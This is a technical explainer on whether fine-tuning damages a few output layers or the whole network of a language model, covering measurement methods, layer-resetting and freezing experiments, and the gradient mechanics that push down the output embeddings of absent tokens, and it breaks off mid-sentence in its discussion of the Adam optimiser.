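# Targeted and catastrophic forgetting: whether fine-tuning damages a few output layers or the whole network

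## What fine-tuning can damage and how layers are compared

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on narrower or newer data, such as computer code, Korean web text or examples of instructions with good replies. The model usually improves on the new material but often gets worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Neither term specifies where in the network the loss arises. Training may have changed only a few layers near the output, or only the table that turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, while the earlier layers still work as before. Or it may have changed the computation throughout the network.

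The choice of remedy depends on where the damage is. The usual protection, replay, mixes some of the original training data into the new data. But Han, Song and Park (2026) note in *A Deafening Silence* that people who adapt a released model can rarely get the original data. Without it, the common defences limit change across the whole network, which reduces new learning as well as damage. A defence aimed at one component would interfere less with new learning, provided the damage is in that component. Han and colleagues cite earlier studies that variously locate the damage in early attention layers, the lower layers in general and the feed-forward parts. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the use of measures such as how far each weight moved, which can accompany forgetting without causing it.

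### From text to token probabilities

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A table of input embeddings holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for each token in the text becomes the starting value of a running total at that position. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back. A layer consists of attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time.

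Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a plain sum. After L layers the vector at a given position is

h_L = h_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L

where h_0 is the input embedding and Δ_ℓ is whatever layer ℓ added. The total after layer ℓ is that layer's representation. In a real model these vectors are long: Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each representation consists of 4,096 numbers.

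Three steps lead from the last representation to a prediction. A final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale and multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. The model then compares the result, h, with a table of output embeddings, which holds a vector w_t for every token t in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's score, or logit:

z_t = h · w_t

Finally the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

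p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so a token's probability can fall when another token's score rises, even if its own score stays the same.

Han and colleagues divide a model into input embeddings, output embeddings and the body, which is all the layers in between. The final normalisation and the output embeddings together make up the output mapping. This division is less clean in some models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models they trained, has "tied" embeddings, meaning that it uses a single table for both input and output, while TinyLlama-1.1B keeps two separate tables. In a tied model, changing a token's output embedding also changes what enters the first layer whenever that token occurs in the text, and the effect can spread through the whole body. The idea of damage confined to the output embeddings is therefore well defined only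 when the two tables are separate.

### What counts as forgetting

Han and colleagues measure forgetting by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. They compute it on held-out text from the old domains before and after training, and take the average rise. This measure detects small shifts, including those that leave the most probable token unchanged. Most users care more about whether the model's answers are still right, and they usually check this by comparing average scores on a test.

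Averages can mislead here. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (ICLR 2026) that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable, so learning one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They track each test item separately. Forgetting, F, is the share of all items that the model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards. Changes from wrong to right count as "backward transfer".

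Multiple-choice tests need a further correction, because some of the flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The expected share of flips from a lucky guess to a wrong answer is then

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are the two accuracies. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 70% to 60%. Behind the ten-point fall there may be 18 items in every hundred that went from right to wrong and 8 that went the other way. Chance accounts for 0.30 / 3 × 0.40, or 4 in a hundred, which leaves forgetting of 14%, noticeably more than the average suggests.

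Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair a model before and after a stage of further training, on 12 benchmarks with close to 100 sub-areas. Counting 10% to 20% as moderate, they found low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning (training on requests and suitable replies), with the worst losses on culture and general knowledge questions and clear gains in mathematics. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on a narrower range of data, forgot much more. But when the team looked at individual answers, part of that loss seemed to come from formatting. Some models gave a number where the test required the letter of an option, and others put the answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a flip may occur because the model failed to retrieve knowledge it still has.

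### Two hypotheses about location

The targeted forgetting hypothesis holds that most of the loss comes from changes to a small group of parameters, usually near the output. If training had kept that group at its old values and changed everything else freely, most of the forgetting would not have happened. The catastrophic forgetting hypothesis holds that the damage runs through the whole network, so protecting any one small group would prevent little of it. These meanings are not standard. Catastrophic forgetting normally refers to the severity of the loss, wherever it occurs, and targeted forgetting sometimes refers to unlearning, the deliberate removal of chosen knowledge.

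"Small" and "most" have no agreed thresholds, and "small" is hard to judge by counting layers because a single layer can hold a large share of the parameters. In one test on Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, Han and colleagues held 38.7 million output-embedding parameters fixed, more than nine per cent of the model. This proportion shrinks in larger models because the output embedding grows only with the vector length, while the rest of the model grows with the number of layers and the square of the vector length. A result that counts as local in a large model may therefore be much less local in a small one. The hypotheses also don't cover every possibility, since a third of the loss could be in one component and the rest scattered.

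Whether fine-tuning damages all abilities equally is a separate question from whether it damages all layers equally. The survey by Harmon and colleagues shows that culture suffers more than mathematics, but it includes no measurements inside the network, so the result is consistent with damage to either a few output layers or the whole network. Damage to a component as small as the final normalisation would hurt every ability at once, because its learned factors act on every prediction. In a model like Gaperon, there are only 4,096 of these factors, one per dimension.

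The reverse case, uneven loss from change in a single place, has a simple mathematical form. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied image classifiers that learn one task and then another, and their experiments led them to the layers nearest the output as the main source of forgetting. To reason about the result, they wrote the output for an input x as a weighted sum of features, f(x) = Σ_μ θ_μ g_μ(x). They then supposed that after the first task the features g_μ stay frozen and only the final weights θ_μ go on learning. A training step on the second task changes the output for an old input by

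Δf(x) = −η Σ_x′ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′), with Θ(x, x′) = Σ_μ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′)

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss, and the first sum runs over the new training examples x′. The quantity Θ measures how far an old input and a new one share features. An old answer can change only if its input shares features with a new one, since Θ is otherwise zero. Overlap does not always cause forgetting. If the second task repeats the first task's data, the overlap is complete but nothing is lost, so Ramasesh and colleagues expect forgetting to be worst between moderately similar tasks. This model changes only in its last layer, yet training can damage some old abilities and leave others intact. Uneven loss of abilities is therefore not evidence that the damage is confined to a few layers.

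The word "local" can refer to three different claims. One is that the representations in the last layers have changed much more than those in the early layers. This claim is about activity and does not show which weights changed. Each representation is the sum of everything added below it, so a change in an early layer's weights can also show up near the top.

A researcher may instead mean that the output embeddings, the vectors w_t, have changed, perhaps only for some tokens. The network's final hidden representation may be unchanged.

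The mildest claim is that fine-tuning changes only the model's behaviour. The model no longer gives the old answer, but its representations still contain the information needed for it, and a different prompt or a small intervention brings the answer back. This is behavioural forgetting without representational forgetting, which would be the loss of the information itself. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for code that, when asked who was the president of the United States, reply with code that often contains the answer. A test that looks for a plain answer may record such a reply as forgetting.

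### A three-token example

A toy model shows why test scores cannot establish whether fine-tuning has damaged a few output layers or the whole network. Its representations have two numbers, its vocabulary has three tokens, and it omits the normalisation. Before fine-tuning, one input has the representation (2, 1). The output embeddings are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, 0) for C. The dot products give scores of 2, 1 and −2, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the model correctly answers A.

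Fine-tuning could either shrink the output embedding of A to (0.2, 0) and leave every representation unchanged, or shift the representation of this input to (1, 1.6) and leave the output embeddings unchanged.

| State of the model | Representation | Output embedding of A | Scores of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2, 1, −2 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 |
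| Output embedding changed | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.4, 1, −2 | 0.34, 0.63, 0.03 |
| Representation changed | (1, 1.6) | (1, 0) | 1, 1.6, −1 | 0.34, 0.62, 0.05 |

In both cases, the model now answers B. The item-by-item measure records the same single flip, and the loss on the correct token rises by about 0.74 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in one case and 0.76 in the other. Nobody could tell from these figures that the body is unchanged in one model and the output table is unchanged in the other.

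*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, states that if two models differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer can account for the whole difference. The shrunken embedding of A is an example of this exception.

The two kinds of damage differ in how many inputs they affect and how they can be repaired. With A's embedding at (0.2, 0), any other input whose right answer was A is also at risk. For example, a representation of (3, 1) used to yield A by a wide margin and now yields B. The shifted representation, as described, affects only one input. Restoring A's old embedding returns the first model to 0.72 but has no effect on the second, because its embedding table never changed. Telling the two causes apart requires comparing or swapping parts of the network.

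### Comparing a layer before and after

To compare a layer before and after fine-tuning, a researcher runs the same inputs through both versions of the model and stores the layer's representations as two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, uses 290 inputs and samples seven depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to the last layer. He averages the vectors over all the tokens of an input, so each input supplies one row. Averaging keeps the matrices small but can dilute a change that affects only one position in the text. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares representations token by token instead.

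Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the more common score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks with a simple idea: do not compare the coordinates of the two representations directly, but ask whether both arrange the inputs in the same way. Within each model one takes the dot product of every pair of inputs, which shows which inputs the model treats as alike, and then checks how well the two sets of dot products agree. After subtracting the mean from each column of X and Y, the linear version of the score is

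CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that fine-tuning has left the arrangement as it was, apart from rotation and overall size, and 0 means that the two arrangements have nothing in common. Many papers plot 1 − CKA, so that higher values stand for more change.

Procrustes distance takes the more literal approach. It rotates one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other and reports what is left over:

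d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. Billa first centres both matrices and scales them to norm 1. The distance then ranges from 0, for clouds that match after rotation, to √2 (about 1.41), for clouds that no rotation brings into any alignment. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, report the square of this distance, which ranges from 0 to 2, so figures from different papers are not always on the same scale.

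A example with four inputs illustrates both measures. Before fine-tuning, their representations lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Fine-tuning then sets the second coordinate to zero. The first two points stay where they were, but the other two both move to the origin and can no longer be told apart in this layer. CKA is 0.71 and the normalised Procrustes distance is 0.77. Half of what the layer encoded is gone, yet a reader who saw only the CKA score might call the two layers fairly similar. Ding and colleagues likewise found that CKA barely changed in real networks when all but the largest directions of variation were lost.

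Both measures ignore rotation by design. Kornblith and colleagues argue that rotation preserves all distances and angles between inputs, and that the numbering of neurons, which a rotation can rearrange, is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues similarly observe that one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream without changing its behaviour, as long as one also rotates every matrix that interacts with it. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score that ignores every invertible linear change, including stretching, gives the same value for any two full-rank representations once they have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. This limits the use of such a score, even though a following layer could undo any of those changes. The problem would affect Billa's comparisons of BERT-base, one of his models, because it has 768 dimensions and he uses only 290 inputs.

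Because CKA and Procrustes distance ignore rotation, however, they can miss forgetting. In the three-token model, suppose that fine-tuning rotates every representation by 90 degrees and leaves the output embeddings unchanged. CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, the same as if the representations had not changed. But (2, 1) has become (−1, 2), and the probability of A has dropped from 0.72 to about 0.04. High similarity at the last layer therefore shows that the geometry has survived, but not that the output embeddings still fit it.

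### Reading a layer and intervening on it

Two other tools deal with the content of a representation. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It applies the model's own final normalisation, output embeddings and softmax to h_ℓ and shows which token the running total favours at that depth:

p_ℓ = softmax(LN(h_ℓ) W)

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes it this way, with LN for the final normalisation and W for the matrix of output embeddings. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist with introducing the technique in 2020. Middle layers may use slightly different coordinates from the last one, so a later variant, the tuned lens, first learns a small correction for each layer. Lens readings have contained facts that a model was instructed not to reveal, which shows that a representation can hold an answer the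 model does not give.

If fine-tuning damages the output mapping, the lens will make even an intact layer look damaged, because it applies that mapping to the layer's representations. In the toy model with the shrunken embedding, the lens applied to the intact representation (2, 1) would favour B. Applying the old model's output mapping to the new model's representations avoids this problem.

A linear probe avoids the output mapping altogether. The researcher collects representations from one layer for inputs with known labels and trains a simple classifier on them, leaving the model itself as it is. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which looks for signs of a hazard at each layer, uses logistic regression:

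P(hazard | h_ℓ) = σ(w_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and w_ℓ and b_ℓ are the probe's parameters. If the probe does well on new inputs, the information is present at that layer in a form that a weighted sum can detect. After fine-tuning, reusing the old probe tests something different from training a new one. If the old probe fails but a new one succeeds, the information is still there but is encoded differently. If both fail, the information is gone from that layer, or at least is no longer in a form that a linear probe can detect.

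A successful probe leaves one thing open, namely whether the model makes any use of the information. *PatchLens* draws the line between observational techniques, which show what a model represents, and interventional ones, which change something and show what the model uses. Similarity scores, lenses and probes all belong on the observational side. The interventions that matter for forgetting are these:

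- Freezing holds a chosen group of parameters at their old values for the whole of fine-tuning, while the rest of the model trains.
- Resetting lets the whole model train and afterwards puts a chosen group back to its old values.
- Swapping runs one model with a component taken from another, such as the new body with the old output embeddings, or the old body with the new ones.
- Patching leaves all parameters alone and replaces an activation during one run with the activation from another run, either for a different prompt, as in *MicroLens* (2026), or from the other model.

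Freezing a group of layers and resetting it can give different results. If the group is frozen during fine-tuning, the other layers may make some of the changes it would have made. If it is reset after fine-tuning, the other layers have already adapted to its new values, so its old values may no longer work well with them. Freezing tests whether changing the group was necessary for the forgetting, while resetting tests whether undoing that change is enough to repair it.

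Han and colleagues turn freezing into a number, which they call the causal share:

causal share = 1 − (forgetting with the group frozen) / (forgetting with nothing frozen)

If the loss on old text normally rises by 0.60 nats but rises by only 0.40 with the output embeddings frozen, their causal share is one third. This share should be reported with the effect on the new task, because freezing the entire model would prevent all forgetting but also all learning. The shares of different groups need not add up to one. If either of two groups can cause the same damage alone, freezing only one prevents none of it, whereas freezing either one prevents all the damage if they can only cause it together.

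## The case that change concentrates in the last layers

A trained network already computes much of what a new task needs. The early layers of an image classifier detect edges, which help to tell dogs from frogs as much as cars from birds. Much of a language model does equally general work, such as tracking grammar. If training can reuse these features, the quickest way to reduce the loss on new data is to change the layers that turn them into answers. The old task depended on the same layers, so changing them makes the network worse at that task but leaves the earlier features intact.

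If fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers, tests other than similarity scores should show it. The network should learn the new task almost as well with its lower layers frozen. Restoring the original upper layers should bring back the old ability, while restoring the original lower layers should have little effect. A new linear probe trained on the fine-tuned network should still be able to do the old task.

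### Image classifiers that learn two tasks in turn

Ramasesh and colleagues tested all of this on three image classifier designs. Their VGG is a plain stack of five stages. ResNet and DenseNet each have four main stages, with shortcuts that carry earlier activations past later layers. In the main experiment, each network first learned to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, then trained on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Training on each task typically lasted 30 passes through the data. The two tasks had separate output layers, or heads, on a shared body. Training on the second task used only the second head, so the damage to the first task had to come from changes to the body. These runs therefore cannot measure damage to an output mapping that both tasks share.

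After training on the second task, accuracy on the first fell by about 18 points in ResNet, 21 in VGG and 39 in DenseNet. To locate the change within each network, Ramasesh and colleagues ran the first task's images through it before and after that training and used CKA to compare the activations at each stage. Similarity stayed high in the lower stages and dropped clearly in the higher ones. The same happened with photographs of faces, and in a variant where both tasks shared a single head. In that variant, the categories stayed the same but their contents changed. For example, "aquatic mammals" meant dolphins in the first task and whales in the second.

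The freezing experiment fixed a block of stages, starting from the input, and trained only the rest on the second task. Freezing the lowest stages reduced accuracy on that task very little, so the network could reuse its old features and those stages did not need to change. The result leaves open how much forgetting the lowest stages cause when they are free to change. Measuring that would require the first task's accuracy with the same stages frozen, but the reported accuracy is for the second task.

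Ramasesh and colleagues tested forgetting directly with a reset experiment. After training the network on the second task, they reset some stages to their values from before that training, starting from the top in one series and from the bottom in another, and measured accuracy on the first task. Resetting the highest stages recovered far more accuracy than resetting the same number of lowest stages. This is good evidence that change concentrates in the last layers, because the restored upper stages still took their input from the altered lower stages. If the second task had badly disturbed the lower stages, restoring the upper ones would have helped little.

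They also trained a linear probe for the first task on the damaged network. As a control, they trained one on an untrained network, since a large set of random features can separate some images.

| Network | Accuracy before the second task | Accuracy after it | New probe, damaged network | New probe, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
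| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |

VGG and ResNet retained nearly all the information, and in DenseNet the probe recovered about five sixths of the loss. Before the second task, such a probe relied mostly on the final layers, but afterwards it gave more weight to earlier ones. The final layers had apparently lost information that the earlier layers still held.

Comparing the main directions of variation in each layer also suggests that change concentrates in the last layers. Ramasesh and colleagues kept the k directions along which the representations varied most, with k between 3 and 7, and measured the overlap between two such sets, V and U, as ‖VᵀU‖² / k. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. After the second task, the upper-layer directions for first-task images overlapped more with those for second-task images than with the ones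 first-task images had before, so the network had begun to represent the old images as if they belonged to the new task.

A side experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues limits how far their finding that forgetting concentrates in the upper layers carries over to language models. In their main experiment, a new task brings a new output head with random values, and the rest of the network at first has to adapt to it. When they trained the new head alone for up to five passes before training the rest, the networks forgot less and learned the new task about as well. Part of the damage to the upper layers therefore came from the random head. A language model that continues to predict tokens keeps its trained output mapping, so it doesn't have this source of damage.

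In the other experiment, the researchers rotated the second task's features until they hardly overlapped with the first task's. The final layer's weights then changed greatly during the second task without causing any forgetting, so a large change near the output is not necessarily damaging.

### Putting old layers back into BERT

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) applied the reset experiment to text. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in masked words. Fine-tuning it for classification means adding a new output layer and training the whole network on labelled examples. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned the 24-layer version on RTE, a set of about 2,500 sentence pairs where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. With the standard recipe, some runs fail, doing no better than always giving the more common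 answer.

They took three failed runs and three successful ones and replaced the top k layers with their pretrained versions, for k from 0 to 24. For each k, they measured how well the model still filled in masked words in Wikipedia text, part of BERT's original training data. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. Restoring around ten of the top layers was often enough to bring perplexity back to the pretrained level. This was also true of the successful runs, although their perplexity had risen much less.

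Mosbach and colleagues argue that failed fine-tuning causes forgetting, not the reverse, as other researchers had suggested. Forgetting usually means losing an old ability while learning a new one, but in the failed runs the models learned nothing new. Their training loss stayed near −ln(1/2), or 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers equal probability. In a failed run, the gradients (the values used to update each weight) almost vanished in the lower layers, and by the end they were nearly a hundred times smaller than in a successful run. They remained large in the new classification layer and the one just beneath it. Training therefore mostly changed the top of the network, and the model lost its old ability without learning the new task.

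The proposed remedy for such failures was to correct a detail of the optimiser that had made the earliest steps too large, and to train for 20 passes over the data instead of 3. With both changes, average accuracy on RTE over 25 runs rose from 50.9% to 67.3%.

On this explanation, the damage was near the output, as the last-layer view predicts, but the failed runs don't support the view's mechanism. Their lower layers survived because the training signal never reached them, not because useful features were left alone for reuse. Only the three successful runs, all on one small dataset, are relevant to that mechanism. Mosbach and colleagues also did not restore layers from the bottom up, as Ramasesh and colleagues had done for comparison. And ten layers out of 24 is more than two fifths of the body, a generous reading of "the last layers".

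The layer at which change begins also depends on the task. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 12-layer BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and dependency parsing (identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on). They compared layers using a method related to CKA. For 5,000 tokens, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of representations in each model, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

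On ordinary Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI model still scored 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model matched the original up to layer 7 and then diverged from it sharply. The parsing model began to diverge earlier, at layer 4 or 5.

Freezing layers gave similar results. Accuracy on MNLI held up as long as the last two layers could change, while SQuAD needed at least four. Parsing accuracy fell with fewer layers frozen. This is surprising if fine-tuning mostly reuses existing representations, because BERT already represents a good deal of syntax before fine-tuning, so parsing should have needed the least change. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a parse tree may take more layers, but they don't settle the question. They also warn that change near the output may partly be a side effect of optimisation, since gradients tend to be strongest close to the loss.

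Their evidence on whether the model had lost anything is more favourable. They probed the representations for eight kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, named entities and semantic roles. No score fell by more than three points after fine-tuning, and some rose. A randomly initialised BERT scored 6 to 41 points lower. Fine-tuning also changed the representations of Wikipedia sentences less than those of text from the new task, which matters because the model's old abilities are normally needed on text of the older kind. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, likewise found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels apart but largely preserves the original spatial arrangement.

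None of this tells us whether the fine-tuned models could still fill in masked words.

### Instruction tuning in models of up to 32 billion parameters

BERT is small by current standards, and the tasks above produce a label, a short span of text or a parse tree. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate text: OLMo2 in four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. They compared each published base model with its instruction-tuned version. They chose these families because other popular models had gone through further training stages that would confound the comparison.

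In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between their average representations was below 1 for most of the network but rose above 12 in the final five layers. There is little doubt that change increases toward the output, since Billa found this pattern in 189 of 190 standard runs.

The size of the change in the last layers is less clear. A CKA of 0.94 still means that inputs are arranged very similarly before and after fine-tuning, at least along the largest directions, which dominate the score. The distance between averages doesn't account for scale, and Zhao and colleagues report that the spectral norm, a measure of how large the representations are, climbs above 500 in the last fifth of the layers. If the representations there are larger, the same relative shift produces a larger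 distance.

They describe the layers between 20 and 80 per cent of depth as stable. In this region the base and tuned models remain close, and measures computed on each model alone stay roughly level. One of these measures is effective rank, which estimates how many directions the representations use. It is highest in the middle layers and collapses in the last fifth of both models, so the last layers already differed from the middle ones before instruction tuning began.

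The last layers convert features from earlier layers into predictions. When Zhao and colleagues read a next-token prediction directly from each layer of the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy was under 5% for the first 50 layers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it then rose above 60% within the last 14 layers, before falling to 52% at the final layer. This fits the last-layer view, which assumes that earlier and last layers have these separate roles.

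Weight changes were less concentrated. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a separate task and measured how far the attention matrices moved in each layer. They left out the feed-forward networks, which hold a large share of a transformer's parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change rose fairly gently, from about 0.05 in the early layers to a little over 0.10 in the last. If it stayed at 0.05 up to the midpoint and then climbed in a straight line to 0.10, the last fifth of the layers would account for about 29% of the summed change, compared with 20% if the change were even.

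To investigate causes, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned versions. On MMLU with the 13-billion model, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001 and swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. They see the same inverted U across datasets and models, but concede that the effects are small. A change of 0.003 is three answers in a thousand. If swapping a fifth of the network makes so little difference, there can't be much forgetting on this test to attribute to any layer.

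### Tuning one part of the network at a time

Their most substantial results come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers for that matrix. Researchers can also choose which layers receive a correction. Zhao and colleagues divided the network into fifths and put the corrections in different segments, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant.

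On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, tuning the middle layers worked best. In the 7-billion-parameter model, tuning only the second fifth of the layers from the input gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for tuning all layers. In the larger models, the best choice of middle layers beat tuning all layers by only three points, with 30% against 27% at 13 billion parameters and 32% against 29% at 32 billion. Tuning only the first fifth of the 13-billion model gave 22%. In the 1-billion model, tuning only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

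A finer test makes the boundaries at 20 and 80 per cent look less secure. The 13-billion-parameter model was divided into tenths, which were tuned one at a time on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. Accuracy was between 46.9% and 47.7% for the tenths from 20 to 60 per cent of depth. It fell to 45.0% for the tenth from 60 to 70 per cent, the same as for the first tenth of the network, and to 42.2% for the tenth from 70 to 80 per cent, so the good region seems to end nearer 60 per cent than 80.

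These scores fit poorly with the simple form of the last-layer view. If a new task mainly required changes to the layers that produce answers, tuning those layers alone should have worked well. It nearly did for BERT on MNLI, but mathematics evidently needed changes further down. Zhao and colleagues conclude that new information overwrites old features in the top layers and combines with existing knowledge in the middle layers. The scores cannot establish that overwriting occurs, because they measure learning, and a layer can be a poor place to learn without being where forgetting happens. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* examines whether a layer's change matches its causal importance.

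### What a one per cent rise in perplexity can show

Zhao and colleagues give one table of results on forgetting itself. They tuned different parts of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model and measured perplexity on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. They treat a perplexity close to the base model's as a sign that the tuned model has kept its pretrained knowledge. The rises in loss below are calculated by taking logarithms of their perplexity figures.

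| Layers tuned | IFEval perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | MT-Bench perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.53 | – | 13.58 | – |
| Third and fourth fifths | 14.54 | 0.001 | 13.60 | 0.001 |
| First fifth, at the input | 14.61 | 0.005 | 13.63 | 0.004 |
| Last fifth, at the output | 14.65 | 0.008 | 13.72 | 0.010 |
| All layers | 14.70 | 0.012 | 13.76 | 0.013 |

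The order is the same on both benchmarks, which gives the case some support. Tuning the last fifth alone produced 71% of the full-depth rise in perplexity on IFEval and 78% on MT-Bench. But tuning the first fifth alone also produced 47% and 28%, so changes near the input did harm too. Each run trained one segment and froze all the others, so these percentages can't be read as the share of the damage each segment causes in full-depth tuning. The table has no figures for how much each model learned. It also has no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know whether a gap of 0.05 between the last fifth and all layers would appear again in a second run.

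Even if every digit is reliable, a perplexity change of about one per cent is too small and too general to show what happened to the model's knowledge. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a factual question, and fine-tuning makes each of those answers 150 times less probable. The loss on those tokens rises by 5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.005, which takes perplexity from 14.53 to about 14.60. The model would have lost practically every fact, yet it would score slightly better than the one with only its first fifth tuned. A slight shift in style across all tokens, on the other hand, could raise perplexity by one per cent without the model losing any facts.

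The choice of text adds to the problem. Instruction tuning is meant to change how a model handles instructions and conversations, so a shift on IFEval or MT-Bench may be partly the intended effect. Mosbach and colleagues tested their BERT models on Wikipedia text, which is much closer to what the models learned in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues already had a Wikipedia dataset for comparing representations. Perplexity on that text, along with a count of individual facts lost, would have been a fairer test of whether tuning the middle layers protects what the model knew.

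## The case that the damage lies in the mapping to tokens

CKA and Procrustes distance compare only representations. In a model with separate input and output tables, a change confined to the output table would leave every similarity score perfect, however much the model had forgotten. The CKA of 0.94 that Zhao and colleagues measured at the last layer therefore gives no information about the output table.

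A language model uses the same table of output embeddings to produce English, code and Korean. Han and colleagues argue that when a model trains on Korean text, much of the loss on other text comes from the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in the Korean text. They explain mathematically why those embeddings move, then use freezing to test whether the movement matters.

### Why training pushes absent tokens down

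At one position in the training text, where the correct next token is y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_s exp(z_s)

Take the derivative with respect to the score z_t of any token t. The first term contributes −1 if t is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s), which is the token's probability p_t. Together they give

∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1[t = y]

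where 1[t = y] is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The score is the dot product h · w_t, so the chain rule multiplies this by h:

∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1[t = y]) h

Training moves w_t against this gradient. For the correct token, the factor p_t − 1 is negative, so its embedding moves toward the representation h. For every other token, the factor p_t is positive, so the embedding moves away from h. The embedding of a token that occurs regularly in the new data moves toward h at some positions and away from it at others, and these movements can balance. A token that never occurs in the new data is never the correct one, so its embedding moves away from h at every position.

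This harms old text only if its representations point in broadly similar directions to those of the new text. After a plain gradient step of size η, the token's score on another input with representation h′ changes by −η p_t (h · h′), so it falls if the two representations are similar in direction and stays the same if they are at right angles. To check the direction of the movement, Han and colleagues averaged the base model's final representations over the new text and compared the result with the main direction in which absent tokens drifted. The cosine was 0.40 for Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on Korean and 0.65 for Pythia-1.4B trained on mathematics. Both values are above the roughly 0.03 or less expected by chance, but below the 0.7 threshold they had set in advance for a good prediction.

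Unlike output embeddings, an input embedding changes during training only when its token appears in the text. In the five models with separate input and output tables, between 35% and 51% of the input-table parameters never received a gradient, whereas every output-table parameter did.

### How Adam enlarges a small push

The push on an absent token is usually tiny. In the three-token model, the input (2, 1) gives probabilities of 0.72 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.01 for C. If B is the correct answer in the new data, the factors in front of h are 0.72 for A, −0.73 for B and 0.01 for C. Plain gradient descent would move C's embedding only about 1/56 as far as B's.

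Developers of language models mostly use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the steps of each parameter separately. It keeps a running average m̂ of the parameter's recent gradients and a running average v̂ of their squares, and takes the step

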